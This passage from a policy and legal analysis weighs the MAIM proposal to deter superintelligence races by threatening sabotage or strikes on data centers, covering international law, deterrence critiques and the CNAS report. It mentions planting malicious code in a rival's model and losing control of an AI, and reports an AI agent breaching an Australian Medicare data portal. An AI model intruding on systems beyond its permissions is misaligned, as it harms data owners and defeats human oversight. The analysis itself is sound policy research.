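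This is the best evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will adapt, but it is thin. Customary law changes when states act on a belief that the law allows what they are doing, and a government can support stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon without accepting a new theory of self-defense. Many of the mild statements also came from American allies with strong reasons not to offend the United States. Those allies might react very differently if China bombed a data center in Texas and cited the same precedent.

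Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison describes MAIM well but offers little legal support for it. Iran had joined a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty in force forbids building superintelligence. Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter against such projects. Iran's leaders had also threatened one of the countries that attacked it, and Iran's forces had fired on that country. The United States and China have no comparable record with each other. If the strikes on Iran were legally doubtful at best, a strike on an American or Chinese data center would be even harder to justify legally.

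Eight months after its limited strikes on Iran in 2025, the United States was fighting a war whose stated aims included destroying Iran's navy. A government that promised to stop after bombing one data center might find that promise hard to keep.

### Threatening a strike

The same law also limits threats. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a government may not declare itself ready to use force if using that force would be unlawful. The Court did not accept that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. A government may therefore keep missiles that can reach a rival's data centers, and it may warn that it will defend itself against an armed attack using superintelligence.

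A state may not announce that it will bomb a data center if a certain training run goes ahead, unless the bombing would be lawful at that point. Under the *Caroline* formula, it almost never would be. A government comes close to making such an announcement when it shares with its rivals an escalation ladder that has kinetic strikes near the top. Hendrycks and Khoja see value in strategic ambiguity. A vague warning would be harder to classify as an unlawful threat, though the rival might find it easier to ignore.

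### The data center as a target

Any strike must also satisfy the law of armed conflict, which lawyers applied to data centers after Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. A drone that hit nearby apparently damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center is a military objective if its present or planned use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. The attacker must establish this before striking and, on the prevailing view, must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the purpose of the attacks was to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military, but Iran had to establish that role before attacking.

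A data center that runs military AI would qualify as a military objective, but one that had trained a model for the army in the past and no longer served it would not. A superintelligence project could be either military or civilian. If the government planned to use the finished system to design weapons, an attacker could cite that plan as evidence that the data center was a military objective. If a company was building the system for commercial reasons and the attacker only feared what might result, the data center would probably be civilian, however dangerous the work inside. The accident scenario again fits the test poorly, because a system that nobody intends to use in war contributes nothing to military action.

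Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military objective and do not count damage to its civilian servers against the attacker, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does count it. Moffet and Travers go further in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, arguing that attacking a shared data center risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They call Iran's attacks likely war crimes.

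An attacker would also have to consider foreseeable deaths from hospitals losing their computer systems, but not the inconvenience of a banking app failing. Attacking a remote site used only to train AI would avoid most of these problems, but the attacker would still have to show that the site was a military objective.

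## Whether the threats would prevent war or start one

A threat's legality does not determine whether it keeps the peace or starts a war. The published dispute over MAIM is mostly about which of these its threats would do. Several critics accept that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence but doubt that threatening to sabotage it would make anyone safer.

### What a racing state has to lose

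Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND eight days after the proposal appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that a state would lose its AI program whether it obeyed the threat and stopped or ignored the threat and was sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose finishing the project is worth *W* more to a state than having no project, sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, and successful sabotage does the victim additional harm *c* beyond the loss of the program. Racing is then the better choice whenever (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pc*. If *c* is zero, racing is better as long as sabotage might fail. If *W* is 100 and *c* is 10, sabotage has to work about 91% of the time before stopping becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show that the threat deters only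 if sabotage almost always works or does far more harm than ending the program.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work so reliably. Abecassis points out that developers track training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something corrupts the run. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two tabletop exercises about a superintelligence race, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, but had not yet seen a game in which hacking, or even missiles, stopped AI development altogether.

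Delaney gives some reasons to think sabotage could be more effective. Chips are still concentrated in a few places. A saboteur could plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so, and leave the rival's government afraid to use its own AI for military purposes.

The other way to strengthen the threat is to make sabotage do more harm by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on this kind of punishment, which brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. It would also be harder to defend legally. A government that bombs a data center can at least say it did only what was needed to remove a danger, but it can't say that about a port it bombed to punish a rival for racing to build AI.

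Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The threats could steer it away from the riskiest methods, and protecting its project would use up money it could have spent on research. They also doubt that any state would keep racing whatever the consequences against such a determined response. The threats could plausibly steer a rival in this way, but states would then be carrying out sabotage regularly instead of just threatening it, and each operation would need a legal defense.

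Delaney's review of the arguments contains a better reply. A state worried enough to attack a rival's AI project would probably also agree to limit its own. The rival would then get those limits in return for stopping, but not if it were sabotaged. If so, the threat depends on a believable promise of restraint, which is harder to make than a threat.

### Acting on poor intelligence

Rehman and colleagues also warned that states might attack too early. Nobody would know exactly when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other obsessively and could easily misread it. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

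In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival's AI progress would be hard to monitor. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms, as it did when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and spying to monitor them looks much like stealing their secrets to win the race. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly concluding that it is about to build superintelligence. Missing a new kind of model could be just as dangerous. A government that fears missing one has a reason to attack on thin evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has a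 reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That seems right about the fear, but it overlooks that a government following the proposal would have cyberattacks ready and would have left its own data centers somewhat exposed, so a false alarm could lead to an attack more quickly.

MAIM's proponents expect inspections to help each side learn what the other is doing. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a red line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line until it has the inspections. The state could threaten something other than the suspect project, but that would be a more dangerous kind of blackmail. Both governments could also agree to inspections because each wants them, but then the threat would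 have contributed little.

Counting chips can mislead, and an outsider who judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it. Arnold notes that the company developed its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required, and that the developers partly credited better algorithms.

Watching data centers can still help a government judge which rivals are able to attempt an intelligence recursion. To learn whether one of them has started, the government needs a source inside that rival's laboratory.

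### Fully autonomous research as a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the recursion as their main red line. Abecassis objects to this choice because the recursion might lead to superintelligence before anyone could respond. That red line leaves almost no room for error. Even if a recursion took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival could respond only in the time left after it noticed.

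The larger problem is that research becomes autonomous gradually. Abecassis expects the help AI gives researchers to grow smoothly, which would let a state approach a recursion in steps too small to justify a response. A model built to be the best at programming would probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

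"Fully autonomous" still has a definite meaning, since it excludes a laboratory whose staff choose the experiments and fix half of the work. But no single event will mark the change. Staff might keep approving experiments long after they stopped understanding them, and a government that wanted to avoid the label could require a person to approve every step. A rival could instead set a limit on the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided. Waiting for 100% would probably mean acting too late, but a rival that chose 60% would have to explain why 59% was safe, and its own laboratories might already have passed 60%.

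Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". The grid example helps their case, although a small rise in the share of research done by AI is less obvious than a blackout. The legal comparison is weaker, because people can live with a word like "reasonable" when a court will settle the hard cases, and no court could settle a dispute over an AI project before a rival attacked it.

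Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Governments could see when a rival crossed such a line, though enforcing it would delay useful AI. A limit on computing power would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. An earlier line also weakens any claim of self-defense, which depends on an attack being imminent.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

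Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with the nuclear standoff it is named after. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable:

- A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line.
- The victim can see the missiles coming.
- The victim knows who fired them.
- Enough of its own weapons survive for it to retaliate.
- The retaliation gets through.
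- Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves.
- Everyone understands all this in advance.

They find that MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they consider the other three uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because states under MAIM disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds and so don't need to retaliate or know who attacked them. This answers some items on the list, but they also concede the most important difference, which is whether a state can wait when a warning is unclear. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait, but a state under MAIM that does so may lose the ability to act. Mazarr complains that this reverses the logic of the Cold War.

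The claim about attribution also conflicts with the MAIM proposal's argument that early sabotage can show a rival it has crossed a line. A rival that doesn't know who sabotaged it may not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might not dare to carry out its threat. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, the policy should also discourage China from sabotaging American data centers.

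Attribution gets even harder when the intruder is an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's Medicare system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Australia, an American ally, treated the breach as a company's failure. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis, officials who expected American sabotage could easily mistake it for the first step on the escalation ladder.

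The break-in would not legally be an act of the United States just because an American company built the agent. The government would generally need to have directed or controlled the operation, or adopted it afterward. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong culprit does so at its own risk. But Chinese officials would need to learn the truth quickly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel will help only if companies notice what their agents have done in much less time than OpenAI's disclosure took to reach Canberra.

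### Which beliefs make an attack likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash approached the question through research on preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

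Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version that RAND later published:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands

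Leaders are most likely to attack a rival if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect fast change and a lasting lead for the first country to build it. They would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders have more time to catch up and less reason to attack.

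Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. This is nearly the reverse of the usual MAIM scenario, in which the country falling behind attacks the leader. A leader that bombed others to stay ahead would have an even weaker claim to self-defense than a country that had fallen behind, and the threat of sabotage would come too late to restrain the leader.

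This work also complicates the hope that norms will adapt once security officials understand superintelligence, because the belief that would lead officials to accept MAIM is close to the one that makes them most likely to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees this as a dilemma for anyone who briefs politicians about powerful AI. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Hendrycks and colleagues as an example of hype about what military AI could do. Even if Lonergan is right, the hype could be dangerous, because leaders act on what they believe.

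If the United States leads in AI, Delaney's rough estimate is a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. Delaney doesn't calculate the chance that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, but the same numbers put it at about 17%. That outcome wouldn't always mean war, but it is the most likely way for one to start. These are one analyst's guesses, and if they are roughly right, MAIM is only modestly more likely to produce a settlement than a dangerous confrontation.

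### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

The idea of attacking data centers reached a much wider audience in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its published summary recommends that policymakers rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI, but it does not recommend a strike. It also says that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which removes much of the reason for a strike.

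Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages in which Stokes says that a country that had fallen behind could try sabotage or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the report describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). So Stokes wants the government to prepare to decide on such measures, but does not urge it to carry out strikes.

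William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might or might not use them. He warned that any such strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 carried his remarks in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), alongside commentary that said technological competition was no reason to declare war but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety.

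Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gave the strongest response. Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. Hu said the aim was to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear, which is also how supporters of MAIM justify their threats.

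Hu holds no government post, and Chinese leaders might react more cautiously. But the escalation ladder in MAIM puts a missile strike one step below broader hostilities, and Hu would skip that step. China would also have a strong claim to act in self-defense after a strike on its territory, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. American planners could not assume that both sides would see a strike on one remote building as limited.

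CNAS also suggests preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would anger China, but it might be one of the safer forms of interference. It narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything, and espionage is easier to defend legally than sabotage.

### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Mazarr proposes replacing the threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, protect its data centers and wider society against AI-enabled attacks, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. The commitment would add little to the UN Charter's existing limits on force, but a promise not to use milder sabotage would be new and more useful, because the law on it is so unsettled.

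The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change how leaders think. If that happened, neither side could be sure that the other would still keep its promise.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They borrow from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and would deter attacks by making the American AI industry hard to disrupt. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attack takes more resources and achieves less. This contradicts the MAIM proposal's advice against drastic hardening.

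Hardening has a clear legal advantage, because a state may protect its own buildings without threatening anyone. But a rival might decide to attack before the protection is finished. If the danger is conquest by a rival, hardening probably makes war less likely. It does nothing to prevent developers from losing control of an AI, and it makes the project harder for outsiders to stop if they do.

A treaty banning the project could deal with both dangers. Article XII of the draft agreement on superintelligence cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and authorizes "Protective Actions" against attempts to build it. States that join can consent to inspections or to having their equipment shut down, and can promise not to treat such measures as aggression. Advance consent to an airstrike is more doubtful, especially if the government objects at the time of the strike.

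The agreement could not do the same to a state that stayed out, because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a country without its consent. Article 103 of the Charter also gives members' Charter duties, including the duty to refrain from force against every other state, priority over their duties under any other treaty. The core of that ban on force is peremptory, so a treaty that conflicted with it would be void. The parties also cannot create a right of self-defense by citing Article 51, which requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. If 150 countries joined and one refused, the 150 could cut off its chip supply and take the case to the Security Council, but their agreement would not entitle them to bomb it.
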